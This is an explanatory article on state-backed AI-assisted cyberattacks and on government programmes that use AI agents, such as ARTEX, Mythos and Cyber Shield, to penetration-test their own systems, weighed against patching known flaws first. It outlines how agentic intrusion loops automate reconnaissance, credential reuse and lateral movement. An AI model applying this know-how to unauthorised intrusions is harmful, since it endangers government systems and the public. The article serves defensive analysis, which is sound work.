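# AI-assisted cyberattacks by states and the use of AI to test the security of government systems

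## State-backed hacking, penetration testing and AI agents

In an AI-assisted cyberattack, an intruder uses an AI model to do part of the work of breaking into someone else's computer system. In November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the federal government's civilian networks, reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The intruders used the kind of software that developers often publish for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find and report its weaknesses. Some researchers and officials think governments should run such software against their own networks first and repair what it finds. *To Defend Against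 Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders in general need AI that can attack, and the FBI recommended automated testing in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Some critics would instead put the effort into weaknesses that owners already know about, while others would restrict the tools and the models behind them.

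In some US notices, "super intelligence" or "SI" means ordinary AI. A presidential order of September 2026 required federal agencies to use the new term in place of "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### What states want from an intrusion

A state-backed group consists of hackers who work for a government or with its support or direction. Much of their work is espionage. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had copied background-check records on about 21.5 million people, and American officials said they suspected China. Other groups prepare for sabotage. They break into a power company or water utility, take little, and keep their access in case of a conflict. In February 2024 US agencies warned that a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon had kept such access to some networks for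 at least five years.

North Korea is the main state that hacks for money. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The remaining motive is influence. The best-known case is still from 2016, when Russian military intelligence officers, according to a US indictment, stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and released them during the presidential campaign.

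Even county governments may be targets for state-backed hackers, because they keep voter rolls, tax files and court records, and many run the local emergency call centre.

State-backed groups were using penetration testers' software before AI agents were available. *From Defense to Offense*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes states using such tools for espionage and sabotage and gives the Chinese group APT41 as an example. Criminals use the same tools, which makes it harder to attribute an intrusion, or judge who was behind it. Analysts usually state these judgements with a degree of confidence. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, the AI attack framework that features most in the official notices of late 2026. CISA's November alert mentioned "numerous incidents"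 but named no government, so it does not show how many were attacks by states.

### From choosing a target to taking data

Analysts divide intrusions into stages in different ways, but the order is roughly constant. The intruder first picks a target because of what it holds or because it happens to run a vulnerable product. The intruder then does reconnaissance, finding out which of the target's systems face the internet, what software they run and who works there. Much of this information is public.

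Next the intruder needs a way in, which may be a flaw in software, a stolen password or an employee who believes a false email. The first foothold is often limited, perhaps to one clerk's account, so the intruder looks for a way to gain administrator rights and reach other machines on the network. A spy will also want to stay unnoticed, sometimes for months. The intruder then carries out the purpose of the attack, which may be shutting something down or, more often, copying data out of the network, which official notices call exfiltration. After a large theft, someone still has to sort through the stolen data.

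AI can help at most of these points. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for reconnaissance, finding and exploiting flaws, deceiving employees, writing simple malicious software and processing stolen data. It expected intrusions to become more frequent and more harmful, but to use familiar methods. CISA's description of the new frameworks eighteen months later fits that forecast, because they add speed and scale without changing the intruders' techniques or the weaknesses they target.

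### Vulnerabilities, patches and the exposure window

Suppose a county office has a login server that staff use to sign in from home, and a mistake in the server's software lets a stranger in without a password. The mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or an error in a system's setup that an intruder could use. A working way of using it is an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day until a fix exists, even if the software's maker already knows about it.

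The maker eventually issues a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. The flaw then stops being a zero-day and becomes a known vulnerability, but the exploit still works against every server without the update. The exposure window is the time from when attackers can first use a vulnerability to when the owner fixes it. If attackers had an exploit on the 1st of the month, the maker issued the patch on the 10th and the county installed it on the 30th, the window was 29 days long. The county could do little except take the server offline during the first nine days, but the other twenty were due to its delay in installing the patch.

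Those twenty days are the dangerous part. The NCSC said in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. CISA (2026) gave a similar reason in June when it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets minor ones wait. The directive cut the federal repair deadline to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. If the county had installed its patch within three days of release, its window would have been 12 days instead of 29.

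Some vulnerabilities are configuration errors that no patch can fix, such as a default password that nobody changed or an account with far more rights than its user needs. These errors remain until someone notices and corrects them.

### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

Practitioners use these terms loosely. Knowles, Baron and McGarr's *Penetration testing market survey* found that "penetration testing" was used for everything from vulnerability assessments to red-team exercises. The differences matter when someone proposes giving the work to AI, because some of these jobs are harder than others.

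A vulnerability scan is the simplest kind of security test. With the network owner's permission, a program identifies the software on each machine, checks it against a database of known flaws, and gives the owner a list of matches. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is still the standard American description. It says that scanners report many vulnerabilities that do not exist and miss others that do, so an expert has to interpret the list. A scanner also grades each flaw separately, so it will mark several flaws as low risk even when together they could give an intruder a path to the centre of the network.

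In a penetration test, a tester looks for that path by trying to break in, in the NCSC's words, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The test shows which weaknesses an intruder could use and how far they lead. The system's owner agrees to it beforehand, usually with the knowledge of its own technical staff, who can help to limit any disruption. *CHECK penetration testing* describes the NCSC's British scheme, in which companies that the agency has vetted carry out these tests for government departments and other public bodies. CISA has offered a comparable service in the United States. According to its fact sheet *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022), the owner receives a report with recommended repairs in order of severity and risk.

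Even a good penetration test finds only some of a system's weaknesses. Unlike attackers, testers have a fixed amount of time and tend to avoid methods that might bring the system down.

In a red-team exercise, testers play the part of a real adversary to test the defenders as well as the machines. This comes close to what Scarfone and colleagues call covert testing, which senior management permits but the technical staff do not know about. Some organisations appoint a trusted third party who can step in before the staff respond as if the attack were real. The team normally stops at an agreed point, such as a certain level of access. It does not try to list every vulnerability, and stealth makes the work slow and expensive. One exercise, which CISA ran at the owner's request and described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, took about three months. The owner gets an account of how the intrusion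 went and what the defenders noticed. After an exercise at a federal agency, described in a 2024 advisory, CISA's team worked through the findings directly with the agency's staff.

Two exercises that CISA made public in August 2026 show what this adds. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the agency ran them at the same time and with nearly identical methods, one at an organisation in the government services sector and the other at a water utility. At the first, the team found a web application that still had its default password and also sent deceptive emails. Security software raised alerts, but the defenders did not respond effectively. At the utility, three employees clicked on malicious links, but staff isolated their machines after about two, ten and twenty minutes, and the team lost its access. eWeek's *CISA Red Team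 Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the utility's staff then let the team back in so that the exercise could continue from the inside, and that the team gained full control, as it had at the first organisation. CISA identified no zero-day at either. A scan might well have caught the default password, but it could not have shown how differently the two organisations' defenders would respond to alerts.

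### How an AI agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and gives back text. If asked how to check whether a server is up to date, it will describe the steps, which a person then has to carry out. An AI agent may use the same model. The difference, according to Darktrace's *AI agents securing the path from intent to action*, is access. Software around the agent's model connects it to tools, so it can run a program, open a web page, search files or log in to an account.

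An AI agent works in a loop. A person sets a goal in plain language. The model selects an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to select the next action. If a login fails, the model receives the failure as input and changes its next attempt. The loop runs until the model reports that it has reached the goal, it hits a limit on time or money, or the person stops it. The FBI's December notice lists rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly found passwords among the common signs of AI-driven intrusions. A loop of this kind would be expected to produce both.

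An agentic offensive framework is software in which AI agents automate the stages of an intrusion. ARTEX is one, and its developer said it was for authorised testing within a defined scope. It contains no model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user connects either a commercial AI service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's control. Once the user sets the objective, the framework needs very little further human input.

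The NCSC thought in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. ARTEX does not strictly refute this, since the agency has found nothing new in the weaknesses that these frameworks exploit, and "advanced" is a demanding standard. Still, the share of the work that people do in an ordinary intrusion has shrunk faster than the forecast suggested.

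An authorised tester can use the same loop with the same goal, but with the owner's consent and set limits on which systems the agent may touch.

### Who protects which systems

Several bodies share the defense of US government networks. Each federal agency runs its own systems, and CISA oversees the civilian ones and can issue binding directives for them, but not for military networks. Directive 26-04, for example, requires agencies to meet repair deadlines, let CISA scan their networks, and confirm every quarter which of their addresses face the internet.

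State and local governments buy and run their own systems, and CISA's directives do not bind them. The term covers states, counties, cities, school districts, tribes and territories. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," the CISA official Chris Butera said of the June directive, according to a report by AFCEA, an association for defence and government communications. CISA "strongly encouraged" states and localities to follow it anyway.

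Federal law allows CISA to give technical assistance to bodies outside the federal government when they request it. CISA's *Cyber Assessments*, a page from about 2024, lists state, local, tribal and territorial governments among those whose systems it tests. In 2021, according to CISA's *Reducing the Risk of a Successful Cyber Attack*, its scans were free for these governments and typically began within a week of a government returning the forms. Governments could decide whether to request the scans and whether to act on the results.

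A state government may also be unable to order local agencies to install a security patch. Arrangements differ, but a state's technology office may run the network for state departments and have no authority over the networks of school districts or county sheriffs. When the maker of a login server publishes a patch, a federal agency that uses the server may have three days to install it. A county that uses the same server receives only a recommendation, and may have no staff free to act on it.

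## The case for testing government systems with AI

Supporters of AI testing have in mind owners like that county, which cannot tell which of its systems an intruder would get into first. Their argument has four premises:

1. Attackers will use AI to probe every system that they can reach from the internet, however small its owner.
2. Human testers, who may come once a year, examine only a small part of a network.
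3. AI makes frequent and broad testing affordable.
4. Owners can act on the results before intruders find the same weaknesses.

They conclude that governments should use the attackers' methods on their own systems first. All four premises are empirical, although the first and the last are partly forecasts. The conclusion also depends on a judgement about priorities, because a government could spend the same money and staff time on something else.

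### Who makes the argument

British officials have made the case for testing government systems with AI most openly. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks tools such as Mythos could be a "net positive" for the country's defences if the right safeguards are in place. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only selected organisations may use it. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* quotes the NCSC on "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" and on government teams finding flaws that would once have taken them weeks or months to find. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports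 that Dan Jarvis, the UK's security minister, had outlined a similar national programme by April 2026.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, took up the idea earlier. General Timothy Haugh, then its director, promoted an automated testing service for suppliers as much cheaper and faster than manual testing, according to Defense One's *New NSA tool aims to automate cyber-defense tests* (2024).

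Fabian, who leads Google's red teams, presents the AI developers' version of the case in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026). Fabian argues that defenders have two advantages: they know their own networks, and they can use the attackers' tools on those networks before anyone else does. Google sells AI models and security services, so it gains if customers agree. Anthropic gains too, and companies that sell automated tests, such as the NSA's supplier Horizon3.ai, gain more directly. The companies' claims may still be true, but some of the most quoted figures come only from them.

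### Attackers' reach and testers' coverage

The claim about attackers has the best support. In its November alert, CISA said that agentic frameworks increase the number of organisations that intruders target and the variety of routes they try. In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that a suspected Chinese group had used an agent against technology firms in Asia. The agent mapped the target and switched between tools without instructions, while a separate framework of several agents looked for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real. Bailey Bickley, who runs the NSA's work with defence contractors, told a conference in August 2025 that there is "no target too small" for an attacker who can scan on a mass scale, although small companies often assume that nobody would bother with them (Defense One, 2025).

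"Every system" may still be too strong a claim when the attackers are states. Fabian expects ransomware gangs, which rely on attacking many targets, to adopt agents readily. Careful spies have more to lose, since an unpredictable agent can attract attention and lose them access that took months to gain. When the NCSC set out its plans in July 2026, it had not yet seen an attack run autonomously from start to finish on a real system, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). But the argument for testing needs only the early stages to be automated, because an agent that finds a way in for a human spy already does the damage that supporters worry about.

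Security professionals widely believe that human tests leave most of a network unexamined, but supporters of AI testing rarely put a number on how much is missed. The timing problem is clearer. Tech Monitor notes that ethical hackers have traditionally tested for weak spots only periodically. If a county's annual test ends on Friday and someone misconfigures a server on Monday, the error could remain for a year until the next test.

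### A British pilot and its costs

The clearest public figure on cost comes from the UK. In the first half of 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held weekly hackathons where government teams used advanced AI models to search for flaws in source code that departments had published. Nine government organisations took part for a month. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models. That is about £32 per finding. The departments repaired every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

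The £13,000 does not include the cost of staff. One team passed each code repository through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's output, and then had a person check every line of the result. Another ran ordinary scanners first, then used models to look for ways to combine minor findings into an attack. Agents produced candidate findings much faster than staff could check them, and careless runs wasted money on unimportant targets. Departments also already knew about some of the 407 weaknesses and had protected against them by other means.

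In the pilot, many models just below the frontier scanned code about as well as the best ones when the process was well designed. This supports the case that testing is affordable, since a government might not need a restricted model like Mythos to get started. However, the teams only read code and did not try to break into live networks. They also worked on published code, which was easier to start with because departments had already reviewed it before release and could send it to an AI company with little further checking. A planned second phase will cover private code.

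### The NSA's tests of defence contractors

The closest evidence for live networks comes from the NSA's Continuous Autonomous Penetration Testing programme, which began as a pilot in 2023 and is free to any company with a defence contract or access to non-public defence information. The NSA wanted a programme that would scale because its contractors now include AI companies, commercial transport firms and foreign-owned utilities that serve bases overseas, according to BizTech Magazine (2025), and many of these contractors have hardly any IT staff.

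The company runs the test itself on its internal network and needs no expertise to do so. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, the software can simulate an attack by an outsider or by an insider with or without a password. After the company repairs a weakness, the software repeats the test to confirm that the repair worked.

Bickley gave the first results in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025), 20,000 hours of testing at 200 contractors had found 50,000 vulnerabilities, an average of 100 hours and 250 vulnerabilities per contractor. The contractors had dealt with about 70% of the vulnerabilities. At one research firm, the test reached a shared drive in five minutes. The drive held more than three million files, some of them about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers.

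These numbers are good evidence that automated tests find real problems in places a human tester might never have checked. They are weaker evidence that owners fix those problems before attackers exploit them. If 70% of the vulnerabilities were dealt with, about 15,000 were not. Bickley said that participants patched much faster than the industry standard, but the published account does not include the number of days. The results also cover only vulnerabilities, not break-ins, so they do not establish whether participants suffered fewer intrusions than similar companies outside the programme.

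Flaws need to be repaired before an attack because an intrusion can succeed within minutes. Snehal Antani, the chief executive of Horizon3.ai, said that the company's tests took a median of 13 minutes to gain control of a network's central account system, and 77 seconds in the fastest case. These figures come from a company that sells such tests, but if they are even roughly right, a small contractor has little hope of stopping such an attack by hand once it starts. Finding a flaw first does not always prevent an attack. Horizon3 (2026) announced in December that its researchers had used Mythos to discover a vulnerability in a file-sharing program, and that intruders had later exploited it.

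The NSA's results also may not fully apply to the AI agents of 2026. In August 2025 the NSA and Horizon3.ai were still exploring how to add agents to the service, so its first year mostly tested an older kind of automation. The plan at the time was to expand from 200 companies to 1,000, out of roughly 300,000 in the defence supply chain. The NSA appears to have published no results since.

### Tests on the US government's own systems

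Work on the government's own systems is more recent and mostly secret. *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the NSA has used Mythos since at least April 2026. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours.

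If that is accurate, it is the most alarming result of any government test so far, and a strong reason to run more. But the claim reached the public third-hand, from Rudd through Warner and then *The Economist*, which Paganini quotes. Nobody has said which systems the model attacked, what access it had at the start, or what counted as breaking in. Breaking in is far easier for a model that starts with an employee's account on a classified network than for one that starts on the open internet. In late June, an official gave the Associated Press a more limited version, saying that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems during a testing exercise.

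Elsewhere in the Defense Department, there are preparations but few reported results. In April, the Army brought 14 security executives to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise meant to speed up its use of AI agents in defence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). Participants talked through a scenario and did not use software to attack any system. In November, Horizon3 announced that its testing product had gained a security authorisation for use by defence customers. The authorisation allows the department to buy the tests but does not show that it has run any.

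On the civilian side, CISA was slow to get access to Mythos. It did not have the model in April, when other organisations were already using it, mostly to look for holes in their own networks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The agency had also lost more than a third of its workforce. By June, officials were considering something close to the full proposal, in which CISA would use the model to scan federal agencies' networks, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026). CISA received the model at about that time, but a week later the White House had still not set clear rules for its use, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

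CISA then began a narrower effort. Its Attack Surface Evaluation team, which also carries out simulated attacks on federal agencies, started running Mythos on the government's source code. Two of the people who told Reuters about the work said it had already found many vulnerabilities, but they did not say how serious these were or which agencies they affected. CISA did not comment. Tarre (2026) points out in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* that the work is a pilot and that staff must still verify and fix whatever the model flags. Like the British hackathons, the pilot would not find a default password on a live server or an account with too many rights.

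No US state appears to have announced an AI penetration-testing programme. In a 2026 survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, 23 states said they used AI in their cybersecurity operations and 21 more planned to within a year, but "cybersecurity operations" could refer to tasks such as sorting alerts or filtering email rather than security testing. *Cyberattackers are using AI. Local governments must, too* (Miller, 2026) uses the survey to argue that the remaining states should also adopt AI. Miller works for Dataminr, which sells AI for detecting threats.

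### Cyber Shield and its critics

Britain has the most ambitious government plan. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC published its outline for Cyber Shield, a national system in which "red" AI agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks as they happened. It would cover government networks and critical infrastructure. Digital Watch lists energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services among the sectors. The organisations that own the systems would control the agents working on them, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

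Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* sets out six requirements for the shield. Its AI agents must be reliable enough, and their decisions clear enough, for owners to trust them on live systems. Agents in different organisations must communicate securely while each answers to its own owner. They must find and fix vulnerabilities faster than people can, and share what they learn about an attacker so that others can respond. The shield must also scan important British internet addresses automatically and be able to block malicious sites across the country at once.

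The Record notes that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, while fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC says that parts of the plan need significant research progress. A red agent that only reports what it finds could therefore arrive years before a blue agent trusted to change a hospital's systems unsupervised.

The timetable is vague. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, spoke of a capability that would be operational within five years. The July outline set out a plan to "test, iterate, scale", beginning with defenders in government and critical sectors, but gave no dates. In November NCSC's annual review still described a programme "to build" such defences (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). The same month NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). If the capability takes the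 full five years, it will be ready in May 2031, at least two and a half years after the attacks NCSC expects by November 2028.

In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio said that most of the organisations concerned depend on old systems and slow patching, so their defences will not run at machine speed whatever the agents can do. Adjei also doubted that public bodies could keep paying for AI on this scale. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asked whether anyone would act on the findings or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the National Audit Office counts nearly a third of government IT as outdated, and that the plan has no published budget.

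The NCSC has answered some of this. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, conceded that the project "faces significant delivery challenges" and said that government could not build it alone. For old systems, the agency tells organisations to patch quickly and replace outdated equipment in the meantime, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. This is sensible advice, but organisations have been hearing it for years. The hackathons are mildly encouraging on Marriott's question, since departments put the findings through their normal repair process and fixed the critical ones. But there were 407 findings, and a national scanner would produce vastly more. The published plans contain no answer to Adjei on cost.

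Michael Jepson, who heads penetration testing at the company CybaVerse, raised a different objection. He said that most organisations that suffer a breach have weak passwords, poor monitoring or badly configured systems, and that these are often not technical flaws that an AI agent would flag. He is probably right about the weaknesses, but his claim that agents would often miss them is doubtful. Horizon3.ai reported that most of the stolen logins in its tests required no advanced technique, and that the usual route to full control was a chain of five to seven steps through weaknesses such as misconfigured accounts and servers. Fabian likewise expects agents to be very good at spotting weak passwords and logins left in files. An agent is less likely to notice poor monitoring, such as security alerts that go unread at weekends, unless the test also includes the people defending the system.

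### A modest version for one state

A state could try this without anything like Cyber Shield. It could begin with the internet-facing systems of departments whose networks its technology office already runs, and add a county only when the county asks in writing. It should leave out emergency call centres and water plant controls at first, because a test that goes wrong there could hurt someone. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* includes safeguards that suit a cautious start, such as giving the AI an account with only the permissions it needs, isolating it from other systems, and using a test environment where possible. The state would also have to settle its legal authority and check what its contracts allow before sending sensitive data to an AI company.

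The technology office could automate an intrusion in stages. Fabian recommends starting with one, such as reconnaissance, and adding others as the team gains experience. For the first few months, a state might have the agent only list exposed systems and likely weaknesses, while people decide which ones to try. Later the agent could test them itself, within written limits and with someone on duty who can stop it.

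Monthly tests of exposed systems would be a large improvement on annual ones, and the office could run an extra test whenever the maker of a widely used product announces a serious flaw. How often the office tests should depend mainly on how fast departments can make repairs, because a department with 200 open findings gains little from another 50.

Human review is likely to cost more than the AI. Suppose a state tests 20 departments and an analyst needs an hour to check each finding. At the British hackathons' rate of about 45 findings per organisation, the first round would produce about 900 findings, or about half a year's work for one person. At the NSA programme's rate of 250, it would produce 5,000, or nearly three years' work. Neither rate will transfer exactly, since one comes from published code and the other from small companies. But a state with two analysts would want to start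 with three or four departments rather than 20.

Each confirmed weakness then needs a named person to fix it and a deadline. The state could borrow the federal three-day limit for the most dangerous weaknesses and allow longer for the rest. If no patch exists, or the system is too old to accept one, the department could disconnect the system from the internet or restrict who can reach it. After the repair, the agent should repeat the original test, as the NSA's service does, because people sometimes patch the wrong server or restore an old setting by mistake. If the state also recorded how many days each repair took, and whether intruders had already exploited the weakness, it could publish the figures that the NSA's first results left out.

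## The case for fixing known weaknesses first

Using AI to test government systems would add to a list of known weaknesses that a state has probably not finished fixing. Critics want states to fix more of those first. They argue that most intruders get in through weaknesses for which fixes have long been available, so a government that cannot keep up with its current repairs gains little from learning about more weaknesses.

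Suppose a county's technicians know of 200 weaknesses and can repair ten a month. A test finds 40 more. An intruder had 240 weaknesses to choose from before the test and will have 230 a month later, just as if nobody had tested. The county may even be worse off, because checking the 40 new findings, at an hour each, would use up a week of someone's repair time. The test helps only if it changes which ten weaknesses the technicians repair first.

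Figures from Verizon, which analyses thousands of breaches each year, support the critics. Its 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that software flaws overtook stolen logins as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives their share of breaches as 31%, up from 20% a year earlier. The typical organisation had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with, and the time to fully repair one rose from 32 days to 43, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, although they expected new models to make the problem worse.

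The NCSC's annual review found that even state-linked intrusions often used flaws that already had patches, Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

### Hutchins's argument

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, made this case combatively in September 2026 in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. He objects to the sale of AI to replace the analysts who watch networks for signs of intrusion. He does not discuss AI penetration testing, but much of his reasoning applies to it. In April 2026 he was principal threat researcher at the security company Expel, according to *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026). Expel sells monitoring, so he has a stake in the subject, though he advises relying on monitoring less.

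Hutchins begins with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without human help. In 1988 a student's worm reached about a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003 SQL Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 million and 16 million computers. A language model is slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

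Hutchins concedes that people still do part of the work in the most damaging intrusions, which are mainly state espionage and targeted ransomware. Automated campaigns often gain the initial access, but a human operator then obtains administrator rights and moves through the network. Security companies warn that AI will speed up this stage. Hutchins thinks a simple script could already do it on most networks, and that attackers have not bothered because they succeed so often manually.

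Hutchins's main evidence on speed comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a higher level of access. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that the average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This shows that attackers could get faster without AI, though AI may have contributed since.

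But his argument does not depend on the cause. The 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to removing the intruder. In many organisations an analyst checks the alert, someone else declares an incident, and several departments then discuss what to do, which can take days. An AI that reads the alert instantly is little use if disconnecting the machine takes another half an hour. Hutchins would have security software automatically disconnect a machine and lock the user's account whenever it detects an unmistakable sign of attack, such as an attempt to steal stored passwords. Most such software can already do this without a language model. He would also protect the passwords so that the attempt fails.

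People can sometimes be quick enough too, as the staff of the water utility were in CISA's exercise.

### What has happened since September

The history of worms and the breakout figures are claims about the past. Hutchins's statement that most attackers were not using generative AI described what he could see in September. He also predicted that attackers would keep choosing whatever was cheap and easy, that most organisations would face faster versions of familiar attacks, and that the usual defences would still stop them.

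Hutchins's description of attackers' habits soon went out of date. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported. It attributed this mainly to published attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Hutchins had reasoned that criminals would rather buy a finished service than build something with AI, but a free framework and a cheap model may now be almost as convenient. His forecast about familiar attacks has held up better, since neither CISA nor the NCSC has found these frameworks using new kinds of weakness.

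It is harder to judge whether AI is faster than a human operator. The FBI said some AI-driven intrusions had reached privileged access in three hours, according to *Criminals are using ARTEX AI agents to speed up cyberattacks, FBI warns* (Arntz, 2026). That figure can't be compared directly with the 29-minute breakout time, because breakout time can end as soon as the intruder reaches a second ordinary machine, possibly long before they gain privileged access.

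The comparison with worms is also imperfect because AI agents can vary their attacks. SQL Slammer was extremely fast, but it could infect only servers with one particular flaw. An agent can try a stolen password, then an old vulnerability, then a badly configured account. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes the opposing case that agents already rival elite hackers and work at "global scale". For a small county, this combination of variety and scale probably matters more than speed, because a skilled human intruder might never have spent an afternoon attacking it.

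### Protections that do not depend on the attacker's speed

Geller (2026) reports in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that CISA's November alert said agentic frameworks had made the usual protections more urgent but had not changed what they were. CISA put reducing exposure first. If a records server does not need to be on the internet, the county can disconnect it, and an outsider then cannot attack it directly, however many requests an agent can send.

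Patching works in a similar way. Once the county has removed a flaw, an exploit for it fails on the first attempt and on the ten-thousandth. The attacker's speed matters only before the repair, so the order of repairs matters too. Directive 26-04 tells federal agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk instead of a standard severity score, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. The ranking depends on four questions, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*:

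- Can the public reach the system?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- Would success give them partial or full control?

The answers determine whether the deadline for fixing a flaw is three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. A flaw that attackers already exploit automatically on public-facing systems must be fixed within three days, including weekends. An agency can sort its flaws this way without attacking any systems.

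Phishing-resistant authentication protects against stolen passwords. An employee proves their identity with a device or security key, which holds a secret that works only on the genuine website. An attacker who lures the employee to a fake login page, even with a convincing AI-written email, gets nothing they can reuse. This does not help if the attacker already controls the employee's computer.

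At that point the county has to limit how far the intruder can go. A clerk's account should open only what the clerk needs, and a computer in the tax office should have no connection to the emergency call centre. An agent that takes over the clerk's computer has to find another weakness before it can go further. These limits also help against zero-days, because using an unknown flaw to break into one machine does not by itself give access to a separate network.

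Rehearsing the response is the exception, because the attacker's speed matters here. CISA wants organisations to practise for AI-driven intrusions and to decide in advance who may disconnect a system. A county that has done so will not spend half an hour looking for someone with the authority to unplug a server. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also highlights this advice. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), the FBI has promoted a six-step programme called Countershift that similarly emphasises preparation and quick reporting.

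### Exaggerated, or real but preventable

Hutchins claims that companies exaggerate the threat from AI and that basic protections are the best answer to it. The second claim can be true even if the first is false.

Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, which he blamed on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. In December the agency wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record. The agency nevertheless says that good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

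The two claims lead to different budgets. If the threat is mostly marketing, a state can keep repairing systems at its usual pace. If it is real, the state has to repair them much faster, and the case for spending on basics becomes stronger. The rise in attacks since September therefore counts against the first claim but doesn't weaken the second. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a direct reply to Hutchins, argues that basic protections work whichever side is right about AI.

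Calling an intrusion "preventable", though, makes prevention sound easier than it is. The word means that the intrusion would have failed if the owner had applied every relevant protection to every relevant system. A county with 2,000 well-protected accounts can still lose its data through one forgotten account.

### The reply from supporters of testing

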